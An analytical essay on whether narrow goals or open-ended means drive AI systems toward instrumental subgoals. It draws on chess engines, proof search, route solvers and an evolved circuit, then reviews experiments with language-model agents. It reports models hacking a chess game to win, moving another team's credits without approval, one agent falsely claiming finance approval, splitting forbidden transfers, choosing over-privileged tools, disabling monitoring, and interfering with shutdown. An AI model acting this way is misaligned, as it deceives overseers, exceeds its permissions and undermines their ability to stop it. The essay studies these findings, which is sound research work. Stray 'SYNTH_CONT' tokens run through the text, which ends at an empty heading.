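In the 2017 match, Stockfish resigned after ten moves in a row with an evaluation at least nine pawns below zero, and AlphaZero resigned when its estimated winning chances fell to 5 percent. Resigning gives up any remaining chance of winning, so a program that could search for ways around the resignation rule would have had a reason to do so. But the rule was a match setting, and resignation isn't one of the 4,672 moves. Stockfish 19 similarly shuts itself down if it receives an invalid position.

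More computing power would help both engines, even with the narrow goal of winning one game. Silver and colleagues found that each played better with more time to think, and a faster machine has a similar effect. The engines' evaluations also include no penalty for taking over another computer. But the engines can neither take nor represent an action that would get them more hardware, while the chess robot that Omohundro imagined can do both.

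People do acquire computing power for Stockfish, though. In the announcement of version 19, the developers ask readers to donate hours or days of processor time. Their goal is also better chess, but unlike the engine, they can think of asking for help.

An engine's good behavior could still be due to its narrow goal. Suppose the programmers gave Stockfish the broader goal of winning as many games as possible over the next century. Its search can't connect a move in this game with the number of games it will win later, so the later games would add the same amount to the value of every move, and the ranking of the moves would stay the same. Making a win worth a billion points instead of one wouldn't change the ranking either.

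Now suppose Stockfish keeps its original goal but gains one new legal move, which lets it put an extra queen on any empty square. It would use this move almost immediately if its search could calculate the results. So for this kind of program, broadening the goal has no effect, while adding a single action has a large one. This favours the means hypothesis, although an extra queen is still only a resource within chess.

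### Subgoals on the board

Winning material is usually an instrumental subgoal in chess. Having more pieces doesn't itself win the game, but an extra rook helps with most ways of giving or preventing checkmate. Mobility and king safety help in the same way. In that sense, Stockfish 8's list of features was a list of convergent subgoals.

But programmers chose these features, so the features reflect what people know about chess more than what an optimizer finds by itself. AlphaZero is better evidence because it began with random play and learned from 44 million games against itself, in which the only reward was the result. Its designers gave it the rules but no piece values and no advice about protecting the king. Silver and colleagues report that it still discovered the twelve most common human openings.

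The paper also includes ten of AlphaZero's games against Stockfish. In nine of them, AlphaZero castled by move 12. Castling usually takes the king to a safer place and brings a rook into play. In the remaining game, AlphaZero captured a knight with its king on move 16, moved the king further up the board on the next move, and still won. These ten wins are a selected sample, but they fit the idea that AlphaZero protects its king only when doing so helps it win.

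Another of the games shows the same thing for material. After its 26th move, AlphaZero was a rook and a pawn behind. But Stockfish's queen was stuck beside its own king, where it stayed from Stockfish's 19th move until AlphaZero captured it on move 35. AlphaZero won that game too. It gave up one useful thing, material, when it could get more from another, having freer pieces than its opponent.

Engines need such subgoals because they can't search to the end of most games. An engine that could search to every checkmate wouldn't need to count material separately. In positions with six pieces or fewer, and some with seven, Stockfish 8 could look up the best move in a database of fully analyzed positions. It could then give away its queen if the database showed that it would still have a forced win.

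The subgoals also depend on the family of goals. In losing chess, where a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, extra material is a disadvantage. Gaining material is a convergent subgoal across the many ways of winning ordinary chess, but not across every goal one could define on a chessboard.

Chess engines provide evidence for instrumental convergence, because AlphaZero developed roughly the same intermediate aims as human players without being taught them. They are also evidence that subgoals stay within what the search models, since an engine captures rooks but does not acquire processors, although both would help it win.

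### Proofs and delivery routes

A chess engine chooses from a short list of moves, which have no direct consequences outside the game. Other optimizers with fixed lists of moves have longer lists, moves with direct consequences outside their task, or both.

Lean is a computer program for writing and checking formal proofs. A system that searches for proofs in Lean starts with a theorem and applies *tactics*, each of which replaces an open goal with simpler ones. Induction, for instance, replaces a claim about all natural numbers with the goals of proving it for zero and proving that if it holds for *n*, it also holds for *n* + 1. The proof is finished when no goals remain and Lean's checker accepts it. These subgoals are explicit, and the system may also prove a lemma only because several later steps need it.

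Unlike a chess player, a proof-search system can have infinitely many options, since there is no limit to the lemmas it could state. But each option only adds to a proof. A system that used Lean in this way to work on the Riemann hypothesis couldn't take over a computer. So how flexible a system's means are, in the relevant sense, depends on whether its actions are of different kinds, not on how many it has.

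The boundary is less secure than in chess, because Lean is also a general-purpose programming language. If a search can write new tactics, its list of actions may not be closed unless the developers also restrict what that code can do. Even with a strictly closed list, if someone misstates the theorem, the search may find an easy proof of the misstated version, which passes the checker but is of no use to the mathematician.

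A delivery company's route solver, by contrast, has effects in the physical world because drivers follow its plans. The solver assigns stops to vans, sets the order of each van's stops and searches for the cheapest plan that meets a set of constraints. It can do harm without having any subgoal. If nobody adds a constraint requiring lunch breaks, the cheapest plan may leave drivers without them.

A route solver can also acquire resources if the people who set it up include a variable for this. Suppose an extra van would save 200 euros a day and renting one costs 150 euros a day. The solver will rent the van if the model includes that option; otherwise, it can only rearrange the existing vans. If the van is instead for sale at 3,000 euros, the choice also depends on the planning period. A solver that plans one day ahead won't buy it, but one that plans a month ahead will, because the savings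 cover the price after 15 days.

The solver can have a broad goal too. A timetable for all of a country's trains for the next year affects millions of people, but a solver that can only choose departure times can't seek a bigger budget for the railway. It is a realistic counterpart to the policy adviser with a fixed list. Its broad goal makes it more likely to use expensive resources already in its model, but doesn't lead it to look for others.

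### Language models told to beat Stockfish

*Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, Palisade Research, 2025) describes an experiment in which systems had the task of winning at chess but could do more than make chess moves. *Specification gaming* means satisfying the literal terms of a task in a way that the people who set it did not intend.

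The researchers told language models to win against Stockfish, which none of them could realistically do by playing well. As Fortune (2025) notes, the models entered their moves through a command line, so they could run other commands as well. They also had a scratchpad in which to reason before acting. Some models altered the game instead of playing it. TIME, which reported the results first, gives these figures for hundreds of trials per model between January 10 and February 13, 2025:

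| Model | Attempts without a hint | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% | 6% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 11% | None |
| o1 and o3-mini (OpenAI) | None | None |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | None, but they tried after hints | Not reported |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | None | None |

In one trial, o1-preview was losing when it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly". Its goal was as narrow as Stockfish's, yet it used a method that had nothing to do with good chess. This is evidence that a narrow goal may not be enough to keep a system to the expected means. But five of the seven models, given the same task and the same kind of access, made no such attempt without a hint, so a narrow goal with open-ended actions often doesn't produce this behavior.

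The percentages are rough. Ladish told TIME that companies change their models without notice, so the same test might give different results later. In preliminary tests o1-preview made more attempts, but the researchers excluded those results because the rate later fell. They suspect OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, which might also explain why o1 and o3-mini never tried. R1's success rate may be too low because heavy demand made the service unstable and left the model with less time to reason. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) lists o3, a later OpenAI model, among those that altered the game in the study, but gives no rate for it.

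*A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who calls it wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it solves the task with "the moves available to it". López, who wrote the paper, adds that the models may not have been properly instructed to make only legal moves, and that breaking such an instruction would have been a real alignment problem.

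The criticism is a reasonable objection to calling the models dishonest, though one could reply that the models certainly know the rules of chess and that most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win under those rules. Whether the word "dishonest" is fair hardly matters for comparing ends with means. Bergstrom says the models had more moves than a chess player has and used them, which is what the means hypothesis predicts.

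*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a general critique of research on deceptive AI behavior, argues that many claims in the field rely on anecdotes. The remark about winning fairly is an anecdote, but the rates come from hundreds of trials. A bigger limitation is that altering a game is not the same as seeking survival or lasting resources. It shows that a system with a narrow goal may choose unexpected means, but not that the system would resist being switched off.

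### When playing fair costs more

Gerson and Aditya later adapted Palisade's setup to study why models do this. They used chess and a larger version of tic-tac-toe, and added a legitimate way to do better. In the tic-tac-toe version, a win added 10 points, and a draw or a loss subtracted 1. The model could get a hint showing the best next move, but each hint deducted points. It first played a practice game that showed how strong its opponent was.

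The measure was the fraction of runs in which the model took a hint, out of those in which it either took a hint or tried to hack the game. With 20 runs at each penalty, three models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro) moved gradually from hints to hacking as the penalty for a hint rose. They almost never took the hint when the penalty was 11 points, which makes a win with one hint worth 10 − 11 = −1, no better than a loss. Gemini 3 Pro was the most inclined to hack and GPT-5 the least. Less capable models didn't respond to the penalty in this way, and they often took a hint even when it made winning worthless.

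This usefully adds to Palisade's study because the models were not forced to choose between losing and altering the game. It also fits the joint view, which holds that behavior depends on the downsides of the alternatives. A model that treated hacking as a loss of 4 points would take a single hint with a 3-point penalty, but would hack the game if the penalty were 5. The actual shift was gradual, so no model had one fixed threshold.

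But the measure leaves out every run in which the model did neither. A model that played honestly in 18 runs and hacked the game in the other two would get the same score as one that hacked it in all 20. The figures therefore measure a model's preference between two ways of getting help, not how often it would alter a game overall. Gerson and Aditya call their findings preliminary.

### Differences besides the actions

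The command line was necessary for o1-preview to tamper with the game, since a player that can only submit legal moves cannot do so. But comparing o1-preview with Stockfish doesn't show that the command line alone made the difference, because language models differ from engines in other ways that could matter just as much.

Language models have read about files, programs and computer security, so they can recognize options that Stockfish couldn't represent even if someone connected it to a command line. They are also far worse at chess. In *Game Arena* (2026), a set of competitions between language models, an analysis with Stockfish found that the weaker models' positions steadily worsened as a game went on. A player that expects to lose has much more to gain from acting outside the game than one that expects to win. In line with this, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues,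 2026) found that most models exploited loopholes in text games more often when the games were harder.

Training is another difference. TIME describes o1-preview and R1 as among the first language models to use large-scale *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error which attempts earn a reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it that developers had given reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the version with this added training gamed the specification more often, by 32 to 170 percent, across eight tasks that did not include chess.

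Both models in each pair had the same available actions, so the training must account for at least part of the difference. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, because the models without this training sometimes did not get far enough in the complicated tasks to find the loophole. On average, the increase was about 300 percent in coding tasks but only 43 percent in the others. Many of the training tasks involved code, so the models may have repeated habits they picked up in training.

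The extra-queen example avoids these confounds because it changes one action and leaves the engine's knowledge and training alone. However, it is a thought experiment about a program that always takes the highest-scoring move. A comparable test on a language model would have to keep the model and opponent the same, give the model a command line in some trials and only legal moves in others, and vary how much the model could win. In both Palisade's study and the later one, the models had only one game to win, so the results can't show whether they would have altered the game more often if they had a thousand to win.

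## Options a system can conceive of and options that physically exist

A computer that runs Stockfish can also delete files and send email, but Stockfish's search never considers doing either. "What a system can do" may therefore refer to any of three sets of options. A system's *physical options* are everything its outputs could bring about, given its hardware and connections, whether or not anyone intended it. Its *represented options* are the ones its model contains. Its *reached options* are the ones its search has time to evaluate, singly or in groups, before it must act.

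A planner carries out the best option it has reached, so an option it hasn't reached can't affect its choice, even if that option exists and the planner's model contains it. A model can also contain options that don't exist, such as using a server that somebody has since unplugged. A planner that chooses one of these will fail.

Designers often describe a system by listing its official commands, but this list may match none of the three sets. It can leave out physical options, because commands have side effects, and it can include options the system doesn't represent, because the system may have no model of what some commands do. The list doesn't show how many options the system can evaluate in the time it has. Even if a system's encodings fix its model, as Turner holds, its outputs have effects on the world that the encodings don't determine.

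### A roster and its reader

Suppose a hospital ward has five nurses and 12 shifts to fill next week. A scheduling program writes a roster, and its only output is text that the ward manager reads. Its goal is to fill as many shifts as possible. Each shift can go to one of the nurses or stay empty, which gives 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, possible rosters. A simple solver that checks a million rosters per second would check fewer than 3 percent of them in a minute.

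Under the rest rules, the five nurses can fill only ten shifts. One roster leaves two weekend nights empty, and another leaves two Tuesday shifts empty. Suppose the probability that the manager would hire an agency nurse to cover both gaps is 0.5 for the weekend and 0.1 for Tuesday. A written warning about the weekend gaps would raise the weekend probability to 0.8.

| Text the manager reads | Solver's estimate of filled shifts | Actual expected number |
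|---|---|---|
| Roster with gaps on Tuesday | 10 | 10.2 |
| Roster with gaps on the weekend | 10 | 11 |
| Weekend gaps and a warning | Not represented | 11.6 |

The solver has no model of the manager, so the first two rosters score equally and it may print whichever it found first. If it prints the one with weekend gaps and the manager hires someone, the roster has influenced her, but the solver didn't choose it for that effect.

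A language model with the same task has learned from many texts about managers and hospitals, so it can represent her reaction. If it chooses the text it predicts will fill the most shifts, it will leave the weekend open and add the warning. The warning may be true and useful, but the same calculation would favour an exaggerated one if that raised the probability to 0.9, even though the goal is still just one week's roster.

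The language model also has to find this option. If it writes a single draft without considering how the manager will react, it is no more likely than the solver to influence her on purpose. Persuasion must also serve the goal. If the goal were to maximize the number of filled shifts on the printed roster, hiring someone afterward would not raise that number.

### Models that leave out the system itself

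Many theoretical models leave out the agent itself, just as the solver's model leaves out its reader. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can see only through the screen and affect only through the controller. He doesn't have to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it. Emmy is part of the world she acts on, so events in it can change her.

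Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI resembles Alexei. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI treats its own policy as something the environment can't overwrite. It therefore can't represent the possibility that hardware damage would change how it chooses. By contrast, according to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), agents that account for their own vulnerability will choose "unintended instrumental actions" to protect themselves.

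A system could resist shutdown even if developers left it out of its own model. An agent like AIXI could still predict that certain events lead to low rewards, and avoid them for that reason. In the same way, a person playing Pac-Man avoids the ghosts despite being in no danger from them.

AIXI also shows that a model can leave things out even with unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI doesn't consider environments containing a second AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Results that assume AIXI considers the true environment therefore don't apply when that environment contains another AIXI.

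Including the agent in the model is also difficult. Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They test it in what may be the simplest possible environment, which echoes each action. For some sequences of actions, this version never learns to predict the echo reliably. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence, and they show that adjusting its probabilities lets it learn any deterministic environment.

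### A circuit that picked up radio signals

Trial and error can exploit a physical option that nothing in the system represents. *The evolved radio and its implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the best-known example. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kilohertz without the capacitors engineers normally use for timing. An evolutionary algorithm chose the settings of programmable switches that connected ten transistors. The equipment built each circuit in hardware and measured its output, and the algorithm used the settings of the better circuits to produce new ones.

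Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. According to Bird and Layzell, these circuits seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough to pass during the two-millisecond measurement. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

The algorithm had a fixed list of switch settings and a very narrow goal, and neither it nor the circuits contained any representation of radio waves. It still produced circuits that used them, because it scored each circuit by what the circuit physically did. Stockfish also has a fixed list of moves, but it scores them inside a model of chess. A fixed list of actions therefore gives much less protection if the system tests those actions in the real world.

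Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the interactions its programmers put in. When they simulated the working oscillators, the circuits failed to oscillate, even with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to have.

A chess program could in principle discover an effect outside the game by trial and error. In an online discussion, one commenter imagined a program whose search uses up the computer's memory, so the operating system shuts down other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and win more often, so training reinforces the wasteful search. It would have gained resources without representing the programs it displaced. A limit on the program's memory would prevent this hypothetical case.

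The roster solver could likewise learn to influence the manager without a model of her. If the hospital kept adjusting it to increase the number of shifts that people actually worked, the solver might come to leave gaps on the weekend.

However, a system can exploit a resource without seeking or protecting it. In earlier experiments, some of Layzell's circuits used the oscilloscope that measured their output as an electrical path to ground. These circuits didn't work if someone unplugged the oscilloscope, but they did nothing to keep it plugged in. To protect a resource, a system needs either a model in which it could lose the resource or many trials in which protecting it improved the score.

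Trial and error also works poorly when only complete success improves the score. Stable oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that Layzell had to reward any strong output, even noise, which is why amplifying radio signals also earned a reward. Trial and error would have trouble finding a long plan to take over a server if only the last step earned a reward, but a planner with a good model can evaluate the whole plan before taking the first step.

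### What an agent learns from many goals

A system can learn such a model even if nobody designs one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that under certain conditions one can recover a model of the environment from an agent's behavior alone. The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent must observe the state fully.

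The agent receives a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. For every goal of depth at most *n*, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. To find out how often pressing a button opens a door, for instance, one could let the agent aim for either at most 30 openings in 100 presses or more than 30. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal, and its choices at different thresholds reveal the probability. If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

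√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.105 for goals of up to 51 steps and at most 0.033 for goals of up to 501 steps. An agent that can handle long sequences must therefore have learned a lot about its environment. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models still had a low average error.

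The theorem is less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at a depth of 51 is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability. An agent could therefore meet the condition without having learned that the transition is possible. This is a serious gap if we want to find out whether a system knows about an unofficial option, such as a command that very occasionally disables a timer. The theorem also excludes permanent shutdown, because an agent can't reach any other state from it.

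The goals in the theorem can be narrow, each concerning only a few states for a short time, as long as the agent can achieve many of them. So if developers train a system on thousands of small tasks and then give it just one, its model might still contain options unrelated to that task. A language model asked to write a roster is in roughly this position, though nobody has shown that language models meet the theorem's conditions.

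The theorem implies very little about an agent that is competent at only one goal. Richens and colleagues prove that one cannot recover any transition probabilities from the behavior of an optimal agent that only aims at the next state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that maximizes a single reward function over a longer period. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions.

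With 100 states and four actions, that is 200 bits, or two per state, which is just enough to identify the best action in each. A full description of the environment would require 39,600 separate probabilities. So an agent can serve a narrow goal perfectly while its behavior reveals almost nothing about what most actions would do.

This doesn't prove that a narrow agent lacks a wider model, because a system may know things that its behavior on one task doesn't reveal. Having a model also doesn't mean that an agent plans with it. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem establishes only that the model exists in the agent's policy. To find out whether a particular narrow agent represents its off switch, one would have to examine the agent or test it on other goals.

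### Can a designer list every option?

In several pieces from around 2015, Yudkowsky argues that designers can't anticipate everything a very intelligent system might do in a complex world. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. The Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't use its known rules to prove that some outcome can't be reached.

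Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates this with a physical game of chess. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, drug the opponent or move pieces while nobody is looking. Despite its title, the article claims only that, for nearly every superintelligence, people should assign a probability of at least one third that it is uncontainable. The exception is a system whose options are no more complicated than reporting whether a mathematical statement is provable.

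A designer can check every option in tic-tac-toe as a purely formal game, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares. Even a perfect player can't do better than draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Nobody can list every game of chess, but in Yudkowsky's example, a novice who can't foresee a chess program's moves still knows that it won't upset the board. So a designer may be able to set limits on what a system will do without listing its options.

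Yudkowsky adds that even the limit in tic-tac-toe holds only if the program can't turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Layzell's circuits make the first step less far-fetched. But picking up a signal, as they did, is much easier than joining a network and hiring someone, and it happened after an algorithm had tested many circuits in hardware. A program that looks up its moves in a fixed table doesn't test circuits or model its own transistors, so it can't find such a plan.

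The Arbital article also notes that a pebble thrown on Earth affects the moon through gravity, but the author doubts that even an AI could make use of this. Physical connections therefore don't make a domain rich unless a system can find and control their effects.

The claim is much more convincing for systems that deal with people or the internet. *rich domain* ranks the human brain above real-world tic-tac-toe and just below the internet in richness. The hospital's designers could in principle list every roster the solver might print, but they have no comparable list of what a page of free text might lead the manager to do. They could make the language model fill in a fixed template, but the model could still choose which nights to leave open.

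## Experiments on language-model agents with narrow tasks

A language model can represent many more ways of filling a ward's roster than a scheduling program can, but we can't infer from this which one it would choose. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured what agents choose in seven small tasks much like the report-writing agent's. The agents work through a command line. They can finish each task in an official way or by a shortcut, such as taking resources that belong to someone else or disabling a shutdown control. The prompt doesn't point out the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools on the computer.

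### A budget shortfall and a machine about to close

In one task, a platform team has run out of cloud credits, and its customers will soon notice unless the agent fixes the budget. The official procedure is to scale down the team's services, request an extension and record the decision, but the agent can take a shortcut by moving credits from another team's account without the finance department's approval.

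In another task, the agent has to finish and submit data analyses before the company decommissions the agent's virtual machine. It is allowed to ask for more time and submit its work with an approved tool. The shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown controls so that the machine stays available. Such interference comes close to resisting shutdown, though the scoring program also counts a forged submission as a shortcut.

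Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models three times on all eight versions of each of the seven tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program scored each run from the state of the computer, without relying on the agent's explanation. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent, a count that includes two manual corrections.

Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, account for 57 of the 86 cases (66.3 percent), with rates of about 17 percent each. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Three tasks account for 73 cases (84.9 percent): the two above and one in which the agent can override a maintenance freeze to continue a software rollout. The overall rate depends heavily on which models and tasks the researchers included, so comparisons between versions of the same task are more informative.

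### Eight versions of each task

The counts below follow from the overall total and the differences between versions that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Official route | Shortcut | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Open | Forbidden | 4 |
| Someone is monitoring the agent | Open | Forbidden | 6 |
| Vague rules | Open | Unclear | 14 |
| Success is critical | Open | Forbidden | 4 |
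| Success is critical, with existential framing | Open | Forbidden | 3 |
| Permission | Open | Permitted | 17 |
| Permission, but the shortcut doesn't help | Open | Permitted | 1 |
| Blocked route | Blocked | Forbidden | 37 |

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the shortcut rate from 1.9 to 17.6 percent even though the agent's task stayed the same. The arithmetic from the coffee robot example helps explain why. When the official route was open, the agents completed 98.9 percent of the tasks, so a shortcut could add only about one percentage point to their chance of success. Once the route was blocked, the official tools were still available but could no longer complete the task, so the shortcut was the main way left to finish.

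In the blocked version, agents took the shortcut in fewer than one run in five, whereas an agent that cared only about finishing would have taken it nearly every time if it could. Some agents may have failed to find the shortcut or make it work, since only 12 percent of the blocked runs were completed. But others found it and declined to use it. In one blocked run of the budget task, scaling down services left a shortfall of 500 credits. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished because a transfer needed the finance department's approval. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance could reconcile the accounts later. The two agents had the same goal and the same means, but they gave different weight to the approval rule.

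In the two versions with permission, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't. This is the most direct evidence that usefulness matters, because the counts should have been similar if agents were simply inclined to use any powerful tool available. The difference is only 16 runs, but any theory of instrumental subgoals predicts its direction.

Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference, but the researchers tried this only with the official route open, when a shortcut could add little. Combining critical stakes with a blocked route would better test whether stakes matter. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also mention PropensityBench, a 2025 set of tests with simulated dangerous tools, in which models often chose high-risk tools under pressure.

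The experiment shows that a narrow goal is sometimes enough to produce instrumental subgoals, at least in some models. It can't show how much a broader goal would add, because none of the eight versions gave the agent one. The ends hypothesis predicted that an agent with a narrow goal would have small subgoals that end with the task. GLM-5.1's transfer of exactly the missing amount fits that prediction. A run by Gemini 3 Flash fits it less well, because the agent reported 580 credits when the shortfall was 80 and falsely said that finance had approved its transfer. Even so, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent strategic planning against users.

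A small follow-up tested the two Gemini models again on the three tasks with the most cases. With the official route blocked, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder to report obstacles reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt. Adding a tool for reporting that the task was blocked, which counted as an accepted way to finish, also reduced it to 4, and the agents filed a report in the other 14 runs. The tool gave the agents more means than before, yet they took the forbidden one less often. The number of available means is therefore a poor guide to risk if one of the new means is a harmless way to satisfy the goal.

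### Changing the tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the task and rules the same and varied whether the model had tools. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, to transfer money in a simulated bank. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger payment into several transfers. In one condition the model could only write a reply, while in the others it could make transfers.

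With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 12 to 85 percent of cases, and Mistral in 0 to 76 percent, depending on how the researchers phrased the request. Without tools, Llama never proposed breaking the rules. In one example, a model refused to transfer $2,000 when it had no tools, but sent two payments of $1,000 when it had a working transfer tool.

This seems to be strong support for the means hypothesis, but part of the result is true by construction, because a model that can't transfer money can't make a forbidden transfer. It is fairer to compare what the models did with tools with what they proposed without them. On that comparison Llama still changed a great deal. Mistral did not always change. When the request described an emergency, it proposed a violation in 18 percent of cases without tools and committed or attempted one in 18 percent with them. (The paper's abstract says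 that both models complied perfectly without tools, which its own results for Mistral contradict.)

An oversized payment is also not an instrumental subgoal. It completes the task directly, though against the rules, and the agent gains no resources or time from it. The experiment shows that the ability to act can change whether a model keeps to a rule. It does not show whether that ability would change how often a model seeks resources or avoids shutdown.

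*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports tests in which eleven models could complete their tasks with either standard tools or higher-privilege tools. Most of the models used the higher-privilege tools at a noticeable rate, although Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so less than 10 percent of the time. The rates rose substantially after the standard tools failed, even though the failures were temporary and an agent could have tried again.

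Agents may end up with more power than they need because powerful tools are more convenient, rather than because they prefer power itself. *FORTIS* (2026), a similar benchmark, found that models tend to prefer tools that need less input, even when they already have the extra information that the narrower tool requires. They also chose tools that work across several resources when they could have applied a narrower tool several times.

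Agents may also not notice how powerful a tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that displaying each tool's privilege level made agents less likely to choose a powerful tool before trying the standard ones. This held for every model that made this choice at a measurable rate, while irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. An agent that wanted the extra power would have had no reason to avoid the tool after learning what it could do. The labels made the agents more restrained by telling them more about their tools, without changing their task or which tools they could use.

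### Changing the goal

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, kept the tools the same and varied the goal and the pressure on the agent, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues did. They measured how often agents schemed, meaning they covertly pursued a goal other than the user's. With only a short-term task and no added pressure, rates ranged from 22 to 32 percent across models. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. Adding a long-term goal raised the rates to between 74 and 81 percent in the four models for which they give figures.

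This experiment doesn't show that a broad goal produces power-seeking subgoals, although at first sight it is the best experimental evidence for the ends hypothesis. Ruan and colleagues drew the long-term goals from a list of power-seeking motives such as self-preservation and influence, and in one scenario the agent's stated goal was to ensure its own continued deployment. The agents thus received as final goals the same things that, according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, they should adopt as subgoals. The experiment does show that models will often pursue such goals covertly once somebody assigns them.

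The rates are also high partly because the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it. A better test of the ends hypothesis would compare a broad goal that has nothing to do with power, such as keeping a product's documentation accurate for the next five years, with a narrow one, such as correcting one page today.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how strongly the prompt urges it to pursue its goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) describes tests that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. When o1 had a strongly worded goal and found messages suggesting that it would soon be replaced, it tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of tests. Without the strong wording, the rate was below 1 percent. The strong wording emphasises the goal but does not necessarily broaden it.

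Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for self-preservation, resource acquisition and attempts to protect a goal from change in more realistic settings. According to a summary by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, scheming was rare under realistic conditions, but its frequency was very sensitive to pressure from the prompt, in passages that encouraged the agent to act with more agency. The rates aren't comparable with the 5.1 percent from *Instrumental Choices*, because Hopman and colleagues looked for covert pursuit of goals that nobody had given the agent, while the later benchmark also counts shortcuts that the agent takes openly to finish its assigned task.

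If small changes in wording can turn a rare behavior into a common one, we can't learn much about a model's propensity from any single rate. It seems safer to rely on comparisons that keep the wording the same, like the one between the useful and the useless shortcut.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment on shutdown is by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) at Palisade Research, which also ran the chess study. They gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The task was narrow and would have ended within minutes.

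According to Chin, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when the prompt told it to allow itself to be shut down. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Later in 2025, Palisade strengthened the instruction to give shutdown priority over everything else. Resistance fell but did not disappear in most models, and Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time. Across these comparisons, mainly the instructions varied, while the kind of task stayed the same.

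Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis which found that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of the models' resistance to shutdown. The models were told both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, and it wasn't clear which instruction took priority. On this view, a model that stayed on was trying to do what it thought the user wanted most.

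This is a good reason to doubt that the models valued survival for its own sake, but a much weaker reason to doubt that survival was an instrumental subgoal. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish the problems does just what Russell's coffee robot does. The ambiguity explains why nothing outweighed the subgoal.

The practical disagreement is about how much interference clearer instructions can prevent. If a sentence that ranks shutdown above the task is enough, developers have a simple remedy, at least for models that follow instructions well. But such a sentence, like a penalty for touching the coffee robot's switch, covers only the kinds of interference that somebody thought of.

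Chin also reports that models resisted more when the researchers told them they would never run again. This is hard to explain by the maths task alone, because a temporary shutdown leaves the problems just as unfinished as a permanent one. Some models may have given weight to something beyond the task, or the more dramatic wording may have evoked stories in which machines fight for their lives.

### Does reinforcement learning make such behavior more common?

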